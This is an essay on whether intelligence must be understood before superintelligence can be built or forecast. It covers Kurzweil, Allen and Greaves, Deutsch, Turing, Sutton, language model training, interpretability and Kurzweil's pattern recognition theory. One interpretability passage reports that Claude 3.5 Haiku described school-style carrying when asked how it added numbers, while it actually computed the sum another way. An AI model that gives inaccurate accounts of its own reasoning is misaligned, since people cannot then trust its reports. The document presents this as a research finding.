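# Must We Understand Intelligence Before Forecasting Superintelligence? Kurzweil, Hofstadter and the Turing Test

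## What does it mean to understand intelligence before forecasting superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Philosophers, engineers and forecasters have argued for decades about whether and when people will build one. A recurring objection is that nobody has a scientific theory of human intelligence, so it is premature to talk about machines that surpass it. The usual reply is that engineers can build intelligent machines, and forecasters can chart their progress, without such a theory. Both sides use "intelligence" and "understand" loosely, and much of their disagreement depends on what those words mean.

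### Intelligence and superintelligence

The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", which is roughly what the word means in everyday use. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) included this definition in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which gathers about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found no standard definition, but many of the definitions overlapped, and they drew on that overlap to write one for research use: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent can be anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program. Legg and Hutter also expressed the definition mathematically.

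We can define intelligence without having a theory of how it works. A doctor can define fever as a body temperature above 38 degrees and diagnose it reliably without knowing what causes it. Legg and Hutter were in a similar position. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that they opened the article containing their mathematical definition by remarking that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". Most of the seventy definitions describe what an intelligent being can do, and few describe how it does it. The psychologists R. M. and A. W. Yerkes defined intelligence as an assemblage of functions "no one of which is completely or accurately known in man".

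General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A program that plays only chess lacks it, however well it plays. Many psychologists treat generality as part of what "intelligence" means. For example, a statement signed by 52 experts and reprinted by Legg and Hutter describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that covers reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience.

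The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the late 1990s, his paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses nearly the same wording. Both versions concern only performance. The early paper explicitly leaves open how such an intellect is implemented, so a machine could qualify without resembling a brain.

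A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human.

### What a theory of intelligence would contain

A theory of intelligence would describe the processes that produce intelligent behaviour in enough detail to explain why a system succeeds or fails. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the best-known account of what such a theory must include. He held that one must understand any information-processing machine, such as a supermarket cash register, at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on.

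At the top level, the register adds. Marr also asked why it adds rather than multiplies, and found the answer in what shoppers expect of a bill. A customer who buys nothing should owe nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, so an analyst can work out what the register has to compute before opening the case.

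The middle level is the method. Suppose two items cost 37 and 45 pence. A register that works in decimal digits adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 82. A machine that works in binary adds 100101 to 101101 and gets 1010010, the same sum by different steps. Marr stressed that how a system represents information affects which operations are easy for it; addition would be much harder with Roman numerals. The bottom level consists of the wires and transistors, or of a brain and a pencil if a child does the same sum by the same carrying rule.

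Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled. Someone who knows only that the cash register adds can predict every correct bill it will print, but not how fast it will work or how it will break down. Marr drew a similar lesson from a bottle of gas. Physicists can relate its temperature and pressure without writing an equation for each particle.

"We do not understand intelligence" could refer to a gap at any of the levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models. In these models, the gap is mainly at the middle level, the algorithm. Engineers know the top level fairly well because they choose the training objective, which in the main phase of training is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). At the bottom level, the company that owns a model has every number in its network, although billions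 of numbers explain little by themselves. But nobody wrote the algorithm. The training process finds it, and researchers then have to work out what it found, rather as psychologists infer mental processes from reaction times and errors.

Poggio (2021), who helped devise the scheme, wrote in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence* that its levels do not strictly apply to the brain. A software engineer can ignore most of the hardware, but Poggio wants neuroscientists to study behaviour, circuits and single cells together, because he expects theory to be sterile without close contact with experiment. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on consciousness in AI, argues instead that Marr's hardware level lumps together the causal structure of a device, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings. If either complaint is right,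 a full theory of human intelligence will take far more work than a theory of a cash register. Poggio summed up the forty years since Marr by writing that "we still do not understand the brain". Critics who want the full theory before any forecasting begins may have to wait a very long time.

### Four things "understand first" can mean

The demand to understand intelligence first runs together at least four claims:

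1. The building claim: engineers cannot build a superintelligent machine until somebody understands how human intelligence works.
2. The timing claim: without that understanding, forecasters cannot estimate when such a machine will arrive.
3. The character claim: without it, nobody can predict what the machine will be like, including what it will do well and where it will fail.
4. The recognition claim: without it, nobody could tell that a superintelligent machine had arrived.

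A person can accept one of these and reject another. Ku and colleagues, for example, observe that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand", which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that understanding must come before building. Yet they think theory is useful for predicting what the systems will be like. Their main example is work by R. Thomas McCoy and others, who reasoned from the training objective alone that a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency ought to make no difference. The researchers tested this on GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have since replaced. When they asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

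That result supports only a mild form of the character claim. The theory was useful, but a patient tester might have found the weakness by chance without it. The theory also covered only the top level, and it was about language models, not human minds.

Poggio instead distinguished building an intelligence from reproducing the human one. He reported an estimate by Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that the chance of engineers winning "the race for intelligence" without help from neuroscience had risen from 10% to about 50%. Poggio still liked neuroscience's chances, but he was plainly prepared to be wrong. He held firm on a narrower claim, that there are probably many forms of intelligence and that engineers are unlikely to produce one identical to ours unless they know all the constraints under which evolution shaped the human mind. He may well be right, but that would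 not rule out superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition does not require a humanlike machine.

The building claim and the timing claim are easy to confuse because the first seems to imply the second. If engineers must wait for a scientific discovery, a forecaster has to guess its date. Critics of early dates therefore often appeal to the "complexity brake", the claim by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves that the mind gets harder to understand as we learn more about it. But the timing claim could be true even if the building claim is false. Engineers might reach superintelligence by trial and error, and a forecaster might still have no sound way to predict how many trials it will take.

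Some forecasters have taken the science into account. Bostrom's early paper made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, based partly on computer hardware and partly on how long neuroscientists would need to learn enough about the brain for engineers to copy its methods. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a commentary on Bostrom, notes that he never defines intelligence, supplies its own definition (using information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a task), and then examines his routes to superintelligence anyway. It is more wary about dates, describing thirty years or more as a difficult span to predict. On that view, one can judge whether a route is plausible without being able to say when it will lead to superintelligence.

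The recognition claim looks the weakest of the four at first. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so we should be able to recognise it by watching what a machine does, without understanding how it works. But judging performance is difficult, partly for reasons unrelated to theories of the mind. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, listed the ambiguities in the related phrase "human-level". It can mean a machine that does a task as well as a person at any price, or one that does so at a person's wage. It is also unclear which people the machine has to match, and at which tasks. And because skills develop unevenly, a machine that has finally matched people at their last remaining advantage will be far ahead of them at much else. People have to resolve these ambiguities by deciding what they mean, because even a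 finished theory of the brain would not resolve them.

A better argument for the recognition claim is that no test covers "virtually all domains". A judge who sees a machine succeed at some tasks has to infer how it would do at the rest, and can do so more safely by knowing why it succeeded. Ku and colleagues draw on an old distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour a tester observes. A model may fail because of how a tester phrased a question, or succeed for reasons that do not carry over to the next task. So it would help a judge to know something about how that particular machine works, which a theory of the human mind might not explain.

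### Kurzweil and Hofstadter

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and forecaster who spent years developing commercial speech-recognition software. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would have intelligence indistinguishable from that of humans by the end of the 2020s, and that the "Singularity", a merger of people and machines, would come in 2045. His account of the mind, *How to Create a Mind* (2012), describes the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. A month after the book was published, Google announced that it had hired him to work on machine learning and language.

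Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, widely known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize. Since the early 1980s, he and his collaborators, the Fluid Analogies Research Group, have written programs that model human thought in tiny artificial worlds. He and Melanie Mitchell developed one of them, Copycat, which solves analogy puzzles about strings of letters. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview* states the group's central belief that "analogy-making is the core of cognition".

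Both men think the mind is mechanical. Kurzweil thinks the brain carries out a kind of hierarchical statistical analysis, and he expects that a computer doing the same would be conscious. Hofstadter's group thinks thought emerges from thousands or millions of tiny processes that run at once, partly at random and often working against one another. Neither view requires a soul or anything else a machine could not have, which makes the two useful to compare. They disagree about how much of the mechanism anyone has understood. Kurzweil subtitled his book *The Secret of Human Thought Revealed* and included a plan for a digital brain. After some thirty years of work, Hofstadter's group wrote that it built its models to understand "the huge gulf" between ordinary computers and human minds. It had spent at least a decade trying to make programs that could observe their own behaviour, and judged that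 it was still at the very beginning.

Kurzweil was confident, but he still accepted the building claim. He thought a machine with human-level intelligence would need an explicit model of the brain's algorithms, and he believed he had one in outline. The critics who call such talk premature share the premise that a model is needed. If engineers can reach human-level intelligence without one, both he and the critics were wrong about that premise.

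## Must intelligence be understood before it can be built?

### Allen and Greaves against 2045

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made the best-known case for the building claim in October 2011, in an essay for *Technology Review* titled "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were attacking Kurzweil's date of 2045. By "singularity" they meant the point at which ever-smarter machines outrun all human abilities. They allowed that it might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

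1. A superhuman machine needs new software as well as faster hardware, because running today's programs faster would not make them smarter.
2. Nobody can write that software without first having a scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Scientists gain this understanding slowly, and it gets harder to gain the deeper they go.
4. So a superhuman machine is unlikely by 2045.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise about software. The complexity brake is the claim that understanding gets harder. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of notes, reprints passages from the essay in which Allen and Greaves say that scientists who look deeper into a natural system typically need more specialised knowledge and have to keep expanding their theories. Their main example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer we look at it, the more neural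 variation we find. They also thought that breakthroughs in brain science come at irregular intervals and sometimes force scientists to reopen questions they had considered settled.

Allen and Greaves defend the premise that software needs prior understanding more carefully than it seems. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a reconstruction by a group that researches AI forecasting, identifies three possible sources of the software in their essay: a detailed science of the brain, a duplicate of a brain, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves rejected duplication because a scan is of little use unless one knows how the scanned parts behave. They rejected building from scratch because AI research seemed far from its goal, and they expected the complexity brake to slow it too.

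So they had considered the ways to build intelligence without understanding it, and judged that none would work in time. AI Impacts thought they had not given enough evidence for that judgement. If we know only that progress is slow and the goal is far off, we cannot tell whether it will be reached by a particular date. The brake argument also has a gap, because progress in a subject can speed up even as the subject gets harder, if the number of researchers and the quality of their instruments grow faster than the difficulty.

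### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book apparently without reading it, since Allen's essay cited only an article from 2001. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of his case. Part of it defends extrapolating trends in computing, which bears on the timing claim. His argument about the brain bears on whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built.

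Allen had said that every neural structure and circuit is unique. Kurzweil thought this impossible. A brain of that kind would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, and he put the amount available in the genome at only tens of millions. Yet the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. He concluded that the genome must specify a modest number of designs that the brain repeats many times over, with experience supplying the rest. If so, scientists have far less to understand than the count of connections suggests. (His theory of the neocortex grew from the same thought.)

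The argument limits how much design the genome can hold, but a short recipe may still be very hard to work out. A file of ten million bytes can take 256 to the power of ten million forms, and knowing that one of them is right is little help in finding it. The product of a short recipe may also be hard to understand, since a few lines of code can generate behaviour that nobody can predict without running them.

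Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding what its parts do. He said researchers would have to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the functional modules connect, and engineers could then borrow the brain's methods. This concedes much of Allen and Greaves's premise. But he added, almost in passing, that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions", which was more damaging to their argument.

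### Deutsch and the missing philosophy

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thought everyone was waiting for the wrong science. His essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, starts from what he calls the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, to any level of detail, whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do. A brain is a physical object, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible. Yet Deutsch thought that the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

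Deutsch blamed bad philosophy. He held that people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, which they do as Karl Popper described, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. They do not extract theories from experience or receive them ready-made from other people. In his view, a programmer who does not know this cannot say what an AGI has to do. He compared trying to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas with trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

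He was nevertheless optimistic. He argued that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the secret must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that we might be missing only one idea. His reasoning has the same weakness as Kurzweil's argument from the genome, because a small difference in DNA may still be hard to understand.

Engineers have since built language models by more or less the method that Deutsch ridiculed, and the models can hold conversations, translate and write programs. Their success is awkward for his argument but does not refute it. He would deny that a widely competent machine is an AGI unless it also creates explanations, and his definition excludes any program that lacks even one cognitive ability characteristic of people. But such a strict definition makes his claim much less relevant to superintelligence in Bostrom's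 sense. A machine that far outperformed people at science and nearly everything else would qualify as superintelligent, whether or not its designers understood Popper's theory of knowledge.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of building a mind without knowing how it will work is older than the field of AI. In the paper that introduced his test, Turing (1950) estimated that a machine would need perhaps a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might just finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work, so he wanted a faster method.

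Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the design as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

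He also saw that the teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He made this point sixty-one years before Allen and Greaves wrote, and it directly contradicts the view that a builder must understand the finished mind.

In 1950 the child machine was only a proposal. Turing had tried to teach one simple machine, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also saw that a teacher who can only reward and punish gives the pupil at most one bit of information each time, so learning even a poem would be very slow. The machine would also need a richer way to receive instructions, and Turing imagined giving it orders in a symbolic language. He could not know how much design work the child machine itself would require.

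### Evolution and emulation

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. In his 2010 article *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, we can too, and probably before long. The article drew 26 commentaries, which Chalmers answered in a published reply, *The Singularity*.

The evolutionary record refutes the strict view that intelligence can arise only from prior understanding, but it provides less evidence about how hard intelligence is to create. Bostrom warned against inferring that evolution was likely to produce intelligence merely because it did so on Earth. Only intelligent creatures can ask how likely that was, so they will find that intelligence evolved in their own past however improbable it was.

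Engineers could also try to rerun evolution on a computer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports his rough conclusion that this would be too expensive for at least a century. One commenter took Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed to be 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is the work done in a year by a computer that performs one arithmetic operation a second. He estimated that 500 billion dollars would buy about 10^20 FLOPS-years, which is too few by a factor of 10^10 to 10^20. Another commenter objected that even this range covers only the neurons. Engineers would also have to design and run an environment in which general intelligence beats specialised tricks, and nobody knows how to design one.

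The first reader also pointed out that engineers training a neural network can calculate how a small change to any of its adjustable numbers would affect its errors, whereas evolution has to test each change by trial. He thought this alone might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten billion. His remark turned out to matter more than the estimate, because modern AI relies on this method.

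Brain emulation would copy the human mind instead of searching for a new one. Chalmers also argued that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation of it would be an AI. The notes on Bostrom's book divide the work into scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scans into a model, and running the model on a large enough computer. Bostrom expected the technology very roughly by the middle of this century. Lincoln Cannon, a writer on religion and technology, thought emulation answered Allen directly. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

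Allen and Greaves had already answered this with an example about birds, in the essay that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discussed. A programmer cannot simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone, but must also know how the parts work together. Research on the worm *C. elegans* supports their argument. The worm's usual adult form has 302 neurons, and biologists published a near-complete map of their connections in 1986. The map did not show how strongly each connection acts, and modellers had to spend decades on such questions.

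Allen and Greaves were therefore right that emulation needs some understanding, but the modeller only has to understand the parts, not why they produce thought when assembled. In Marr's terms, a good enough copy of the hardware would reproduce the algorithm too. Emulation remains possible, but engineers have taken a different route. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed researchers about which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of a group at AGI conferences chose brain emulation, while none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors did.

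### The bitter lesson

Engineers instead had large networks learn from large amounts of data. The best-known defence of this approach is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and found that researchers repeatedly built what they knew about a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then computers became much cheaper, and simpler methods that used more computation overtook those programs.

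Many researchers had tried to capture how good chess players understand the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, in programs that combined it with learning by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods based on hidden Markov models. These models infer a sequence of unobserved states, such as the sounds a speaker intended, from an observed signal.

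Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He thought the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so engineers should build in only methods that let a machine discover them. His view of the mind's complexity is very like Allen and Greaves's, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that if the mind is too complicated to understand, that is a reason to stop trying to program it by hand.

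The examples Sutton chose come from problems where success is easy to measure. A chess program either wins or loses, and a machine that learns by trial and error needs some such signal. Sutton's lesson also leaves much for people to understand. Modern vision networks still have a built-in assumption that an object remains the same when it moves across the image, and someone had to realize that this would help.

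Sutton himself doubts that language models are a clean example. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous computation but also take in much human knowledge from their training text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models may be a poor guide to how anyone will reach superintelligence, but they still show how far engineers can get without a theory of the mind.

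### How engineers train a language model

The process begins with text, which a program splits into tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The engineers then set up a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the network draw on information from earlier tokens. The network then gives a probability for every token that might come next.

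Suppose a network is given "the cat sat on the" and the next word in the text is "mat". If the network gives "mat" a probability of 2%, the training program scores its error, or loss, as minus the natural logarithm of 0.02, which is about 3.9. At 50%, the loss would be about 0.7. The program then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeated over trillions of tokens, these corrections turn a random network into one that predicts text well.

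This also gets around Turing's obstacle, because the written record provides the richer channel he was looking for. A reward or punishment conveys at most one bit of information, while revealing which of 100,000 tokens came next can convey nearly 17 bits.

Engineers then train the network further by showing it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which makes the network more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The score may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check on whether mathematics or code is correct.

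The makers understand a good deal of this. They wrote the objective and designed the architecture, and they can predict how the loss will fall as the model grows. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the parameters would lower it to about 1.92. An engineer can estimate the loss before paying for training, which gives unusual control over a machine whose workings are obscure.

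But the formula contains nothing about grammar, arithmetic or geography. An engineer can use it to forecast how well the model will predict text on average, though not what procedures the model will learn to do so. This is the gap at Marr's middle level that Ku and colleagues described.

### Finding the algorithm afterwards

Interpretability researchers try to recover those procedures by examining the trained network. Two results from 2025 concern addition, the task Marr's cash register performs.

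In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released the year before. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, using units called features that people can interpret more easily. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. To test the trace, they altered features inside the original model and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

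Researchers found that the model used two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer while the other worked out the final digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and the two results combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had evidently learned to add and to explain addition separately, so its explanation did not show how it had computed the answer.

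In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three smaller models, including GPT-J from 2021, represent a number partly by its position on several circles. One circle completes a turn every ten numbers, so 37 lies seven tenths of the way round and 45 lies five tenths. Adding these gives one full turn and two tenths, so the sum ends in 2. Circles of other sizes help determine the remaining digits. When the researchers replaced the models' internal values with values calculated from this scheme, the models could still do much of the addition.

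Nobody designed either method, and researchers explained each one only after the model had been built, about four years later for GPT-J. The explanations are also still partial. Lindsey and colleagues said their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Two-digit addition is among the simplest things these models do, and researchers are much further from explaining how one writes a working program or a decent essay.

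### Is the whole project impossible?

Some critics think that general intelligence cannot be built, whether or not we understand it. Jobst Landgrebe, from a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued this for years. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) took the ability to hold a human conversation as a necessary condition of general intelligence. They claimed that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master dialogue in its full generality. Nobody has an explicit mathematical model of dialogue, and they thought that machine-learning models could not be extended to handle it.

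Landgrebe and Smith later made a broader argument. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) holds that computers can only partially emulate complex systems such as the human mind and body, much as a forecast partially emulates the weather. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) adds that people act in open-ended environments that are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if a long enough record of it reveals the statistics of everything it will do. In a non-ergodic environment, what a machine learns from past data may not hold in the future.

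Defenders of AI reply with two arguments. The first is theoretical. Deutsch's universality principle implies that some program could emulate a brain, and the universal approximation theorems prove that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. The second is that AI's scores on standard tests are rising. Landgrebe and Smith reject both arguments. They see serious problems in the appeal to physics, and they argue that many tests are unreliable because the questions were faulty, had leaked into the training data, or had become targets for developers to optimise against.

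Landgrebe and Smith are right that the theoretical reply shows at most that a suitable program or network exists, not that any feasible amount of training would find it. But their own argument has a larger gap, because a superintelligence does not have to emulate a human being. Weather forecasts are only partial emulations, yet they are far better than what a person could predict by looking at the sky. To rule out superintelligence, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every partial model must fall short of human performance across most domains. People face the same unpredictable environments and have also learned only from the past, yet they cope well enough to count as intelligent.

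In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) used a proof to argue against learning at scale. They imagined an engineer with unlimited access to perfect data about what people do in various situations. She has to produce a program that behaves as a person might, but it only needs to beat chance by a small but meaningful margin. For example, if 2 of 100 possible behaviours would be humanlike in some situation, a random guess succeeds 2% of the time and her program must do somewhat better.

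The researchers showed that any efficient general method for this task would also solve an NP-hard problem. Nobody has found an efficient method that works on every case of such a problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. As the situations become more complex, the resources required would soon exceed anything available. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition might be a form of computation, but they deny that anyone could in practice obtain a humanlike machine by training it on human behaviour.

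In a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers every pattern of behaviour that could be fed to the learner, including those constructed to be as hard as possible, and human behaviour may be nothing like those. Repairing the proof would require defining "humanlike" precisely and accounting for the fact that any particular learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

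This reply seems right insofar as the theorem is meant as a limit on real engineering. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a network of three units is a hard problem of this kind in the worst case, yet engineers now train networks with billions. The theorem still shows that learning from data comes with no general guarantee. Anyone who expects more data and computation to produce a complete human mind therefore needs a reason to think that human behaviour is one of the easier cases. The success of language models is some evidence that much of human behaviour is, but it doesn't show that all of it is.

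### Which premise failed

Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware would not be enough, and they may well have been right that brain science gets harder as it advances (the "complexity brake"). But they were wrong that the kind of software they had in mind requires a prior science of human cognition. They assumed that people would have to write it. Engineers instead wrote a training procedure that produced the software. This approach did not depend on neuroscience, so the complexity brake did not stop them from building broadly competent machines while the science of the mind remained incomplete.

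Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the claim that intelligence must be understood before it can be built could still be true of superintelligence. Training may stall before reaching that level, perhaps at the creation of explanations, which Deutsch thought essential, and engineers may then need a theory of intelligence to make further progress. But the general rule that understanding must come before building no longer supports this narrower claim, so anyone who believes it now has to say where training will stall and why.

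The character claim has held up better. An engineer could use Hoffmann's formula to estimate how well a model would predict text, but not to foresee that it would add numbers by moving around a circle, or that it would describe its own arithmetic incorrectly. Engineers have had to build models first and discover such things afterwards, by studying one small task at a time.

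## How does Kurzweil say the brain produces thought?

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), published about a year after his exchange with Allen, Kurzweil set out his pattern recognition theory of mind. According to the theory, the whole neocortex runs one basic algorithm. A small circuit learns a pattern, recognises it when it recurs, and helps to predict it. Kurzweil thinks that hundreds of millions of these circuits, connected in a hierarchy, account for everything from reading a letter to writing a novel. The theory mainly addresses Marr's middle level, the algorithm.

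Kurzweil uses "hierarchy" to mean that people can represent an arrangement of parts with a single symbol, then use that symbol as a part of something larger. For example, a person gathers many facts and images under the word "Indonesia", then uses Indonesia as one part of "Southeast Asia". Kurzweil thinks the mechanism behind this is simpler than its results. He wrote that a single neuron is more complex than the overall structure of the neocortex, and he compared the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture produced by repeatedly applying the formula z² + c.

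Kurzweil had held some version of this view since boyhood. Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain* reports that he wrote a paper at 14 proposing that the brain is essentially a pattern recogniser. Much of his later evidence concerns how uniform the neocortex is. He cites the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that it consists of much the same column of cells throughout. He also points to people blind from birth, in whom a region that normally processes edges and shading handles language instead. In Brian O'Keefe's interview *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), Kurzweil acknowledged that much of neuroscience assumes instead that different regions run different algorithms.

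### A single pattern recogniser

Kurzweil's basic unit is a module of about 100 neurons that detects one pattern. Signals enter the module through fibres called dendrites and leave through a fibre called an axon, which carries them to other neurons. An active input means that a module lower in the hierarchy has detected one part of the pattern. The parts have to arrive in the right order.

For each input, the module stores three numbers: how important the input is to the pattern, how large it should be, and how much its size tends to vary. In speech, size means duration. A module for a spoken word might store a long expected duration for a stressed vowel, with high variability because people stretch their vowels, and a short expected duration with low variability for a "t".

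The module combines these numbers with the incoming signals and computes the probability that its pattern is present. If the probability passes a threshold, the axon fires. Its signal also carries a magnitude, which modules at the next level can take into account. A module can fire even when some inputs are missing, which is how Kurzweil explains why we can recognise a thing when we see only part of it.

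Signals also travel down the hierarchy. When nearly all of a module's inputs are active, it sends an excitatory signal to the modules for the missing parts, which lowers their thresholds. Inhibitory signals from above raise thresholds. Forte Labs' *A Pattern Recognition Theory of Mind*, a summary of the book, gives the example of a man who believes his wife is in Europe. His belief raises the thresholds of the modules that recognise her, so if he sees her in a grocery shop, he needs more evidence than usual to recognise her and does a double take. Inhibitory signals can also come from below, when the parts already detected do not fit the pattern.

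### Reading a smudged word

Kurzweil often uses the word APPLE to show how the levels work together. The lowest modules recognize single strokes. The modules for two diagonals and a crossbar feed a module for the letter A. *125. Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind* (2014) explains that the axon of that module connects to the module for every word that contains an A, so no word module needs its own description of the letter.

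Now suppose a stain hides the middle bar of the E. The numbers below are only illustrative and leave out size and variability to keep the sums simple.

1. The modules for A, P, P and L fire. The APPLE module gives each of its five letters a weight of 0.2 and has a threshold of 0.9. Its total so far is 0.8, so it does not fire.
2. Since only one input is missing, the APPLE module sends an excitatory signal down to the E module. This lowers the E module's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7.
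3. The E module gives the upright stroke a weight of 0.4 and each of the three bars 0.2. With the middle bar hidden, its total is 0.8. That would normally be too low, but it exceeds the new threshold, so the E module fires.
4. The APPLE module's total rises to 1.0 and it fires too.

The same mechanism can produce mistakes, because a module will fire on very little evidence if a downward signal lowers its threshold far enough. That could explain why people so often read the word they expected in their own writing and overlook the misprint.

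In a 2014 talk, transcribed online as *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking (Full Transcript)*, Kurzweil extended the example to higher levels of the hierarchy. Some five levels above words, one module might combine a fabric, a tone of voice and a perfume, and fire when his wife enters the room. Ten levels above that are modules for irony, humour and beauty. He said these modules are no more complicated than the others, and that the complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath them.

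The neocortex is only one column thick, and its levels exist only in how its modules are connected. According to Forte Labs, signals take between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a second to cross each level, so recognising a face can take up to a second. The brain makes up for this by running its modules at the same time. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million chess positions a second, while Kasparov said he examined less than one. In Kurzweil's account, Kasparov could still compete because he compared the board with perhaps 100,000 familiar positions at once.

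### Where the 300 million comes from

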